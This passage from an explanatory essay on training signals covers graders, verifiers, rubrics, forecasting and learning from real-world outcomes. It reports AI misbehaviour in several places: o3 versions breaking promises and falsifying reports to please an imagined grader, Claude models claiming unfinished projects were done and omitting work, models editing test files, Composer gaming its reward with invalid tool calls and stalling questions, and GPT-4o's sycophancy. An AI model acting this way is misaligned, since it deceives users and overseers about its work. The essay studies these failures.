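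The researchers also asked whether the fabrication was deliberate deception or a failure to recognise that a claim had no support. The covariance can't distinguish the two, because it is the same for a lie and a careless mistake that impress the listener equally.

### Habits that earn reward and the pursuit of reward

A model can exploit a grader without representing it. It might skip difficult tests, for example, simply because training reinforced that habit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking, by contrast, as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeker can exploit an error it has never met in training if it can guess that the error is there.

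As the replicator equation implies, training can't separate a reward-seeker from a model that follows the developers' intentions while both behave identically. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed what models believed about the grader and measured the effect on the models' behaviour.

Researchers trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task regardless of the consequences, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how AI systems behave, because a model might simply have imitated such descriptions. They gave the two parties opposing wishes because, in early trials that described only one party's wishes, models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing.

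Let $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ be how often a model shows behaviour $f$ when it believes that the grader $G$ favours $f$ and the developer $D$ favours the opposite. The measure is

$$R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

A model scores zero if it ignores both the grader and the developer, above zero if it sides with the grader, and below zero if it sides with the developer.

The researchers applied this to versions saved during the training of o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. These versions had gone through reinforcement learning for capabilities but no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could then complete its task only by breaking the promise.

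| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The pattern was similar in a test that involved falsifying regulatory reports and in trivial matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more strongly against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Behaviour changed comparatively little over training when the conflict didn't involve the grader, which makes it less likely that later versions were simply better at absorbing the documents.

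Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to edit the test files. On one style choice, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, shifted towards the grader by an average of 33 percentage points before this training and 86 after it. For the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose only from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so at least gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something broader than how to edit them.

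This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make behaviour depend more on beliefs about a grader. But the trend comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the increase was weak or uncertain on some tests. Training on the documents might also change a model in unintended ways. The late version of o3 would be a poor guide to safety-trained products.

The trend is consistent with the prediction in *Physics of RL* that diverse training favours reward-seeking, but it doesn't test that prediction, because the researchers didn't vary how diverse o3's training was. The toy model behind the prediction also assumes that getting better at doing a task in the ordinary way never helps with doing it in the reward-seeking way. The toy model's author thinks this assumption is probably unrealistic.

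### Looking successful

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt described a less calculating pattern in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. When he gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 long, difficult projects, the models often stopped early and reported that they had finished, with long lists of achievements and check marks. They tended to skip the parts that were harder to do and harder to check with a program. In one case, Opus 4.5 left out substantial parts of a replication of a published experiment without mentioning it.

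Greenblatt calls this apparent-success-seeking and attributes it mainly to how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in reinforcement learning. A grader who can't easily see what is missing will often score a report that omits a failed experiment higher than one that admits the failure. Omission then covaries positively with the error, even though it lowers true value.

He found that AI reviewers had a similar weakness. Their assessments could correlate surprisingly poorly with real progress, partly because runs that involved cheating and exaggeration achieved less but looked better. Reviewers also missed much more cheating when nobody told them what kind to look for.

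These are one researcher's impressions, supplemented by those of colleagues, and he says his projects were unusually hard and autonomous. Some failures may reflect a lack of ability, but it is hard to explain by inability alone why a model typically admitted at once, when he asked, that it hadn't completed all its instructions. He gave a 70 per cent chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year on work of comparable difficulty, and 45 per cent that it would be virtually gone. He expected it to last longer where even experts disagree about what counts as good work.

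Some users of the same models reply that this behaviour is a reflex rather than an attempt to achieve a goal. A user can explain that exaggerated reports are a nuisance, and the model will readily agree, then exaggerate again. If it were trying to satisfy the user, or even to make a careless judge think the user was satisfied, the explanation should change its behaviour. On this view, exaggeration is a habit that was rewarded in training and continues where it no longer brings any reward.

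The disagreement with Greenblatt is smaller than it looks, because he also thinks that much of the behaviour, perhaps most, comes from a "kludge" of drives that did well in training. He doubts that the models are consciously working towards a goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly classifies rote patterns, such as hardcoding the answer to a faulty test, as reward hacking rather than the pursuit of reward.

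The reply is convincing about models that supposedly want to please their users. It is weaker against the reward-seeking explanation, because a model might be responding to an imagined grader whose preferences differ from the user's. The o3 experiments show that some models respond to their beliefs about graders, at least on tasks that resemble their training. Both explanations could be right, in different situations. Højmark and colleagues' method could help determine which one fits exaggeration. If a model stopped exaggerating once it believed that graders punish exaggeration, that would be evidence that the behavior is not a reflex.

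What developers should do depends on whether the model has learned a reflex or become a reward-seeker. A reflex may fade if developers correct the grading and train again, though they might have to do so for each habit separately. A reward-seeker would learn what the corrected grader rewards, and could still exploit any remaining error.

### Scoring the same task twice

One proposal for measuring the problem would give each task two scorers, one easy to game and one robust. For example, a developer might ask an AI assistant to improve a spam filter by adding examples to its instructions. The easily gamed scorer would test the filter on 40 messages the assistant has seen. The robust one would test it on new messages and check whether the assistant copied any of the original 40 into the instructions.

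Suppose the filter starts at 75 per cent. Honest work might raise it to 85 per cent on both sets. Copying the test messages into the instructions might instead raise it to 95 per cent on the old set and 76 per cent on the new one. The 19-point gap shows that most of the gain on the old set does not carry over to new messages.

If both scorers use the same scale, true value cancels out of the difference:

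$$s_{\text{easy}}-s_{\text{robust}}=e_{\text{easy}}-e_{\text{robust}}$$

This isolates error, but any error the scorers share also cancels out. A filter might do well on both sets because all the messages came from the same few senders. Wahi therefore separates new test cases, which can reveal memorised answers, from a new evaluator, which can reveal tricks that work on the old one. A test that changes only one can miss the other problem.

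Developers also have to keep the robust score out of training. Redwood Research suggests holding back some high-quality checks to detect reward hacking, and warns that a developer who trains on all of them can no longer notice it. Choosing between finished models by their robust scores leaks some of the same information, but more slowly. If a company keeps finding a gap between the training score and the robust score, competition may also push it to train the gap away instead of investigating the cause.

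Paired scoring works best where someone can establish true value without too much effort, for example by using new spam messages or a longer set of program tests. For a research strategy or an argument in philosophy, the more careful scorer may be another expert with the same blind spots as the first, and a small gap between their scores could mean either that the work is good or that both missed its flaws.

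## Exact checking in mathematics and programming

A computer can often check whether a solution to an equation or a short program is right, so developers don't need a second expert to score each attempt. In *Verifiability*, Karpathy argues that a network can become extremely good at such tasks because it can practise them. Older software, by contrast, automated tasks that people could specify step by step, such as bookkeeping. He says a task suited to practice must be resettable (the model can start a new attempt), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automated process can score each one). When a task doesn't meet these conditions, he thinks a model has to rely on imitation or on skills that happen to carry over from other training.

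School algebra meets all three conditions. A merger negotiation meets none of them, since the companies can't return to their starting positions, each attempt takes months, and no program can score the deal. But a task can be rewardable even if the automatic score is a poor guide to true value. Karpathy's examples of verifiable tasks include the time people spend watching videos. A program can count the minutes exactly without measuring whether the viewers were glad they watched.

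### Eight attempts at one problem

Many developers train models on such checks with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method that Qiu and colleagues compared with evolution strategies. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, divide a round of it into four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem.
2. A grader scores each answer.
3. The training program compares each score with the rest of the group.
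4. It adjusts the parameters so that answers with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely.

The training update uses only the score, so any program that outputs a score can be the grader. In *Decomposer* (2026), for example, a model writes code meant to reproduce a piece of music, and the training program runs the code and scores the output.

The comparison in step 3 gives answer $i$ the weight

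$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar r$ is the group's average and $\sigma$ is the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and earn 1, while the other six earn 0. The average is 0.25. The squared distance from it is 0.5625 for a correct answer and 0.0625 for a wrong one, which averages 0.1875 over the group, so $\sigma$ is 0.433. Each correct answer gets a weight of $0.75/0.433$, or +1.73, and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433$, or −0.58.

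| Answers that pass, out of eight | Weight of each pass | Weight of each fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | no passes, or 0 | 0, or no fails |

A rare success therefore counts for more than a common one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that if every answer in a group fails, all the weights are zero and the group adds nothing to the update. A model thus learns nothing from exact checks of its attempts at a theorem it never proves, so developers need problems that it sometimes solves.

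Now suppose that two of the six wrong answers also pass. Half the group earns 1, so each of the four passing answers gets +1 and each of the others gets −1. The two wrong answers that pass rise from −0.58 to +1, while the correct ones drop from +1.73 to +1, so half of the positive reinforcement goes to errors.

The model can still improve, because the six wrong answers have an average weight of −0.33, well below the +1 of the correct ones. Rad and colleagues show that the gap between the two averages is

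$$\frac{J}{\sigma}$$

where $J$ is the share of correct answers that pass minus the share of wrong answers that pass. In the example, $J$ is $1-\tfrac13$ and $\sigma$ is 0.5, so the gap is 1.33, down from 2.31 with a perfect check. If the checker's mistakes are random, correct answers gain on wrong ones whenever $J$ is positive. Rad and colleagues trained a small model on Python tasks with artificial errors in the rewards. It improved when $J$ was positive, stayed about the same at zero and got worse below zero.

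They compare GRPO to natural selection, but their equation has the same squared factor, $[p(1-p)]^2$, that slows ordinary gradient training on rare behaviours. Because of this factor, when two correct methods earn equal rewards under GRPO, the more common one grows faster and eventually crowds out the other, whereas under the replicator equation their ratio would stay the same. This may partly explain why Ba and colleagues found that GRPO concentrated a model on fewer ways of solving a problem.

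The formula is less reassuring if the wrong answers that pass have something in common. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of faulty checkers and concluded that how often a checker makes an error matters less than whether the model can find and repeat it. In one of these studies, researchers planted a flaw that made an arithmetic checker accept wrong answers containing the word "python". The model trained with this checker got 0.6 per cent of its answers right, compared with 85.6 per cent when trained with a checker without the flaw. The model did not exploit a flaw that worked only half the time, because doing so brought too little reward.

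A higher test score after training with exact checks doesn't prove that the exactness of the checks caused the improvement. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a mathematics test by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards can't teach a model which answers are right. One explanation is that the model had already seen the test, since it could complete more than half of the problems after reading the first 60 per cent of each. On a test that the model hadn't seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Other researchers think that the way the training algorithm, GRPO, limits the size of its updates strengthened habits the model already had, and the question is still open.

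### Exactness without stakes

A failed proof does no harm to the model that wrote it, and harsher scoring wouldn't help. Suppose developers scored each wrong answer in the group calculation at −1,000 instead of 0. With two correct answers out of eight, the average would be −749.75 and the standard deviation about 433. A correct answer would be 750.75 above the average, and dividing by 433 gives +1.73, as before. When answers can only pass or fail, dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the penalty. The size can matter in methods that don't divide this way, but a larger penalty mainly makes each step larger and adds no information about which answers were right.

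Exact checks work well in training because the verdict is right and the model can try again thousands of times. A proof checker's verdict is a perceived result, like any other grader's, but it almost never differs from the truth about what it checks. A reliable training signal therefore doesn't require real consequences. A wolf does face real consequences, since failure can kill it, but it can't restart a failed hunt, and luck often decides the result.

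Stakes can still help indirectly. A company that loses money when its tests miss a fault has a reason to improve the tests, and improved tests grade code more accurately.

### What a proof checker certifies

Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step, is probably the most exact grader in wide use. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) says that Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013 for proving that code is correct. A person or a model writes definitions, a statement and a proof. Lean's kernel then checks that the proof derives the statement from the definitions, earlier theorems and a few axioms.

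An accepted proof establishes its formal statement, assuming that everything it builds on is sound. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore recommends further checks. Users can list the axioms a theorem depends on, which should be only Lean's three standard ones. A gap marked with the placeholder "sorry" appears in the list as an extra axiom. For the strictest check, a person writes the statement separately, and a tool called comparator confirms in a protected environment that the submitted proof establishes that statement. The manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead.

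*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows why users should list the axioms a proof depends on. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Trail of Bits found that two parts of Lean contradicted each other about whether the result of an operation on text was empty. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a few lines were enough to "prove" Fermat's theorem, and Lean's editor marked them as correct. The kernel wasn't at fault. The proof depended on an extra axiom that makes Lean trust compiled code, and this axiom appeared in the list. Lean's developers fixed the bug within days.

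No tool can check whether the formal statement means what its writer intended. If someone formalising Fermat's Last Theorem forgets the word "positive", the statement becomes false and therefore unprovable, because $0^3+1^3=1^3$. If they accidentally require $n$ to be both greater than 2 and less than 2, the statement becomes empty and trivial to prove, because no such number exists. An audit of five collections of formal problems, cited by Gupta and Joshi, reported 4,833 faults, including unprovable statements that lower a model's score and empty ones that inflate it.

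Translating into Lean can introduce such errors even when the kernel works perfectly. In another system they describe, a model first turned an ordinary answer into a formal statement and then had to prove it. About 15 per cent of the answers the system accepted were wrong.

### What tests and answer keys miss

Most training in mathematics relies instead on scripts that compare final answers, and these mainly err by rejecting correct ones. A script that compares characters may mark "0.5" wrong when the key has "1/2". In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, at least 99 per cent of the answers the scripts accepted were right, but the scripts rejected between 7 and 14 per cent of correct answers. Accepting wrong answers is rarer but can be more dangerous, because a model can learn to repeat them. One checker accepted any answer that was off by one when the correct answer was at least 10,000.

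For programming, the usual check is a test suite, which runs the program on selected inputs. If a program fails on a share $f$ of all inputs, it passes $k$ randomly chosen tests with probability

$$(1-f)^k$$

A program that fails on 1 per cent of inputs has an 82 per cent chance of passing 20 tests and a 5 per cent chance of passing 300. These figures assume the favourable case, in which the program and the tests are independent. In training, developers run the same tests repeatedly and reinforce whatever passes, so a model can end up making the mistakes that the tests miss.

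Ordinary test suites let many incorrect programs pass. When researchers gave HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, 80 times as many tests, models' measured success fell by up to 19 to 29 per cent. In another study, a program that searched for loopholes found an incorrect fix that passed all the tests on 28.5 per cent of a sample of real software tasks.

A proof can cover every possible input, but only for the property that someone wrote down. GenProg's "sorting" program always returned an empty list. If the formal statement required only that the output be in order, a proof checker would correctly certify that program for all inputs. To exclude it, the statement must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. Adding more tests doesn't check unstated requirements either. Some requirements are hard to state, which is one reason maintainers may reject code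 that passes every test.

### Machine-checked results of late 2026

In early September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995, so the new achievement was the computer check. Dozens of copies of Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and the tool comparator confirmed that the statement of the theorem matches the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

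A proof this long depends heavily on exact checking. The finished proof contains about 29,500 intermediate theorems. If each had an independent one-in-ten-thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that all were right would be $0.9999^{29{,}500}$, or about 5 per cent. Because Lean checks each theorem, one agent can safely build on what another has proved. Even with exact checking, the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that recorded which theorems depended on which.

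On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had made with Claude. This 1859 conjecture concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the release contained about 17 million lines of Lean but no readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day.

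Their checks corresponded to four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted the week before. Two concern the theorem: does its Lean version mean the same as the ordinary one, and is it really what the code proves? The others are about the software: does Lean accept the code without errors, and does the proof exploit a kernel bug? Nobody has to follow the argument to answer these questions, so mathematicians can know that the hypothesis is true before they understand why. At about the same time, another mathematician posted a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis by a human author, written in the ordinary way. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

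In December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. It constructed a space that is equivalent to the four-dimensional sphere under continuous maps but not under smooth ones. The theorem checked in Lean establishes that at least one such space exists, which is enough to refute the conjecture. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the accompanying papers contain results that the Lean theorem doesn't cover, including that infinitely many such spaces exist.

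The papers also reach the main result by a second route, using methods that Kim Morrison helped develop. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, was delighted but noted that this route had no Lean proof yet, "so maybe it is nonsense!" The joke reflects how much mathematicians now rely on Lean. Computational Complexity reports that in September, Tristan Buckmaster had held back one of his results on fluid equations because Lean hadn't finished verifying it.

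These results show what a model can do with an exact checker, but they don't show how much of its ability came from training with one. The models could also use Lean while they worked. Anthropic says Claude appears to test its ideas on partial Lean proofs, much as it might run a numerical simulation. Alpöge had also guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis for months.

### Rubrics for open-ended work

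Developers want to train models on open-ended tasks in the same way. *Writing-Zero* (2025) was an early attempt to apply group-relative training to writing. Since then, a common method has been to have a model grade answers against a rubric.

Each criterion in a rubric has a weight, which an answer earns by meeting the criterion if it is desirable or avoiding it if it is undesirable. Suppose a question about headaches has three desirable criteria: listing the warning signs of an emergency (weight 3), saying when to see a doctor (2) and giving the maximum dose of a painkiller (2). One undesirable criterion is recommending aspirin for a child (3). An answer that meets the first two and doesn't recommend aspirin, but omits the dose, earns $(3+2+3)/10$, or 0.8. The GRPO calculation is then the same as with a test suite.

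Let $c$ be the score that an answer would earn if someone applied the rubric perfectly. The error in its actual score $s$ then has two parts:

$$s-v=(s-c)+(c-v)$$

The term $s-c$ is the error from the grader misreading the rubric, and $c-v$ is the error from the rubric not matching true value. With Lean, the first error is close to zero, so only the second needs attention.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measured both parts of the error. Researchers at Scale AI, which supplies training data, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts. Some runs used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b. A reference panel of three leading models from different companies also graded the answers but had no part in the training.

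Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had newly credited. They counted a credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it.

| Training grader | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Share of new credits that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
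| Strong | Medicine | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak grader agreed with the panel on most criteria before training, but by the end most of the new credits it gave were wrong. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end.

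The two graders made the same kinds of mistakes, although the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied a claim without stating it, or merely addressed roughly the right topic. Each kind accounted for about a third of the wrong credits.

The strong grader greatly reduced the first part of the error, but the second part remained. The researchers asked the panel to compare medical answers from before and after training with the strong grader. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent when it did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

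The likely reason is that about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could be misleading or padded. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were false. This explanation rests on correlations, since the researchers didn't train a model with rebalanced rubrics. The comparison also relies on other models as judges, and each set-up had only one training run.

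*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes making rubrics harder to exploit by randomly leaving out some criteria when scoring, so that a fixed template no longer reliably earns a high score. This requires a one-line change to the reward program and no additional grading, but it can't penalise a fault that none of the criteria mentions.

*RubricArmor* (2026) addresses missing criteria more directly. Before training, its method simulates how a model might exploit a rubric and revises the rubric to catch the faults this exposes. This resembles Krcah's second attempt to measure jumping, except that the search for loopholes comes first. The method can close only the loopholes the simulation finds, and someone or something still has to recognise that the resulting answers are bad.

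## Training on outcomes in the world

Developers can score an attempt with a proof checker or a rubric before anyone acts on it, or they can wait and score what happens next. Waiting brings the model closer to the wolf's situation, while still using gradient training.

### The case for learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI systems should learn mainly from outcomes in the world. They object to "human prejudgement", in which an expert rates a proposed action without seeing its effects. They think such ratings limit what a model can learn, because raters can't reward strategies whose merits they don't recognise. They propose "grounded rewards" that come from the environment instead. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can judge it better than an expert who has only read the recipe.

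They also argue that a model trained on the expert answers of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events as the work of spirits, and that the experts of the time would have approved. People got past such beliefs by running experiments and revising their principles.

Their main example of success is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. It was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This supports training on exact checks, but it is weaker support for training on outcomes in the world than it seems, because no proof had to have any effect there.

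Silver and Sutton's list of possible grounded rewards includes energy consumption, exam results and profit, but also "likes". They accept that pursuing a single signal wouldn't give people an assistant they could steer, so they suggest a reward network that combines signals to suit the user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The network would change if the user was dissatisfied. A person's judgement would still determine which outcomes count.

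### Forecasts

Forecasting suits this kind of training because a forecast rarely affects the event. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The model read headlines from before a chosen date and gave a probability $p$. Its reward was

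$$R=-(p-y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The squared error is called the Brier score. If the event's real probability is $q$, the average reward is

$$\operatorname{E}[R]=-(p-q)^2-q(1-q)$$

The model minimizes its average squared error by answering $q$, the event's probability. The remaining error is due to luck, which no forecaster can remove. For an event with a 70 per cent chance, the average squared error is 0.21 if the model answers 70 per cent and 0.30 if it answers 100 per cent.

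The questions had already been settled, so the researchers didn't have to wait for results. They trained the model on the questions in date order and only once, because by a second pass it would have memorized the outcomes. In a larger run, they added 100,000 automatically generated questions.

| Forecaster | Brier score on 1,265 later questions (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 |
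| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 |
| Model after the larger run, combining seven forecasts | 0.190 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 |

Standard GRPO made the model overconfident. It divides by the standard deviation, which does no harm when answers can only pass or fail, but here it removes information about how far apart the scores are. If an event has a 90 per cent chance and the model makes two forecasts, 90 and 100 per cent, the 100 per cent forecast scores 0.01 higher when the event happens and 0.19 lower when it doesn't. On average it scores 0.01 lower. But in a group of two, GRPO gives the higher-scoring forecast +1 and the other −1, whatever the margin. The 100 per cent forecast then averages $0.9-0.1$, or +0.8, so training favours it even though it is overconfident.

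With standard GRPO, 39.3 per cent of forecasts were in the top or bottom tenth of the scale. Without the division, 7.9 per cent were, but the model sometimes wrote gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for such text when they scaled up.

A correct record of what happened can still be a poor guide to who forecast well. Suppose each event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 70 per cent while another always says 80 per cent. The second forecaster scores better whenever the event happens, which is on about seven questions in ten. The first forecaster's Brier score is better by only 0.01 on average, and it takes about 336 questions for that advantage to reach twice its standard error.

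Later researchers have also trained models to search for evidence. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a model on more than 2,100 settled Polymarket questions and let it search the web, with filters to block information from after the cut-off date. The model scored 0.254 on 265 questions, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5 per cent of the cost. The gap in accuracy is small enough that luck could easily explain it, so the saving is the more convincing result.

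Training on outcomes also requires a way to determine what happened. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), a separate resolver determines the outcome using later information that the forecaster can't see. This is easy for an election result and harder for whether a ceasefire held. *FutureWorld* (2026) replaces old questions with a live stream, which keeps future information from leaking to the forecaster but means that training again has to wait for outcomes. It also describes another live system that rewards forecasters by scoring their reasoning against a rubric, so the score is again a judgement.

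Training on past events works for predictions because the events would have happened whatever the model predicted. It works much less well for actions. For example, a company's records show what happened at the price it charged, but not what would have happened at a different price.

### Accepted code

Cursor, a code editor, can score suggestions within hours because its users respond to them all day. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If users accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

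$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25$$

The model therefore gains by making a suggestion only when the chance that the user will accept it is above 25 per cent. The system handles over 400 million requests a day. Releasing a new version and collecting the next batch of responses takes one and a half to two hours.

The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and the acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. Since $0.79 \times 1.28$ is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before for the same number of requests. Most of the benefit therefore came from showing users fewer suggestions they didn't want.

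A key press is a real event, but it records what the programmer thought of the code before running it. The absence of a key press is even harder to interpret. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open version of this method in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. Good code is therefore recorded as rejected if the programmer looks away to answer the phone.

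Cursor also trains Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks, on users' responses. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a round takes about five hours. The new version's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often than the previous version's, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies.

Composer also learned to exploit its reward. The training program originally discarded any attempt with an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided negative scores. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward didn't penalise code it hadn't written. The developers noticed that Composer was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

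They argue that such tricks are harder to get away with when real people are trying to get work done, because annoyed users expose them. This is plausible for an assistant that stops editing, but training on real use offers much less protection against behaviour that users like.

### The sycophantic update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

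The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem. Together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A modest change in the weights of the reward's components can reverse what training favours. Suppose, using invented numbers, that flattery lowers an answer's main score by 1 but raises its user rating by 2. If user ratings make up 30 per cent of the reward and the main score makes up the rest, flattery changes the total by $-0.7+0.6$, or −0.1, so training discourages it. If user ratings make up 40 per cent, the change is $-0.6+0.8$, or +0.2, so training encourages it. This reversal doesn't require any individual rating to become less accurate.

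Each thumbs-up was a real response from the person the answer was meant to help, but it was still a perceived result because it recorded whether that person liked the answer. Silver and Sutton's cake-eater has experienced what the score is supposed to measure, whereas someone who asks whether to quit a job and gives the reply a thumbs-up a minute later has not yet found out whether the advice was good. OpenAI similarly said in its first account, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

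The tests before release didn't catch the problem. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and in a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. The trial had the same weakness as the training signal: it relied heavily on what users liked. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favourable numbers. OpenAI recognised the mistake after two days of monitoring the released model, which included feedback from users. People's reactions can therefore reveal a fault as well as reward it, depending on what developers ask and when.

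### Laboratory experiments

The result of a chemical reaction does not depend on who proposed it. Periodic Labs, which is building automated laboratories, wants to train models on such results. Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs* quotes the company's aim of building "a physical reward function" to replace human preferences. According to the company's launch statement, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025), its laboratories will also supply negative results, which scientists seldom publish.

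Such training has already worked on a very small scale. *Scientific feedback reveals productive regimes beyond training conventions* (2025) describes a tiny network, not a language model, that chose a chemical reaction's ingredients to reach a requested yield. Its reward was the negative of the gap between the requested and measured yields. It first learned from examples that used only one ligand (a molecule that helps the catalyst work) for each task. After 2,000 scored attempts, it chose ligands outside those examples about 70 per cent of the time, and its error had fallen.

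This fits Silver and Sutton's claim that measured results can lead a system beyond its human examples. But the researchers looked up every result in a published table instead of running reactions during training. They could do this because chemists had already measured 3,955 of the 3,960 possible combinations, and most scientific questions have no such table.

Even when a laboratory is available, it can test only a small fraction of what a model proposes. 机器之心's *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026) reports that Claude produced 318,000 protein designs in 64 hours. After filtering, a laboratory tested 211 of them, about one in 1,500, and 17 met the target for binding. Zitnik's *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026) says that checking many mathematical candidates costs almost nothing, while biomedical tests are slow, expensive and only partly informative.

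A model can also use experimental results without being trained on them, by reading them before it proposes the next experiment. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) tested this on CRISPR screens, in which biologists alter many genes to find which ones affect a cell. Every language model tested did worse when the researchers hid which earlier choices had succeeded, so the models were using the results. A system trained specifically to adapt to such feedback did better still.

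If experiments cost too much, developers may replace them with predictions. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a model to propose improvements to other models. Scoring a proposal properly would have required a full training run, so another model predicted the gain from records of past experiments. The records contain real outcomes, but the reward for a new proposal is again a perceived result. The researchers also had to mark down repeated proposals, because the predictor might score them highly even though they added no new information.

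### Robots

Robots act directly on the world, and a survey, *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), lists reinforcement learning from their use among the current ways to improve them. At the robotics company Physical Intelligence, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, trained robots to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes. The robots already knew how to attempt these tasks from human demonstrations. Each round of further training had three steps:

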